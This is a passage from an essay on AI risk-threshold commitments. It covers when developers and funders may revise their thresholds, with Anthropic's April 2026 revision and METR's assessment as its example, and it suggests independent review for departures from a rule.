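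Anthropic made a good revision of this kind in April 2026. Its threshold of two years' progress in one could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. The company specified the pace of improvement before outsiders had the result of METR's assessment that autumn. The two readings would have led to very different answers in that assessment, since staff reported a far larger gain in productivity than METR found in the pace.

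For a developer, however, "before the result" is hard to define. Developers see a model's abilities during training, months before the public does, and can often predict the next score from the trend. The change to the insider footnote came before the release of Claude Opus 4, but probably after the company knew much about the model. A developer's revisions should therefore apply only to models whose training has not yet begun, and an outsider should keep a dated copy of the text. A funder who relies on published scores has less inside knowledge to misuse, so a 90-day delay is probably enough.

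The rule should set a minimum and leave her free to do more when other evidence is alarming. If she wants to do less than she promised, she should have to persuade someone who gains nothing from the decision and publish the reason. This makes her more likely to act on a false alarm, which is tolerable when the most she has promised is $600,000 in grants. It would work poorly for a rule that shut down a company, where an independent judge should review any decision to do more or less than the rule requires.
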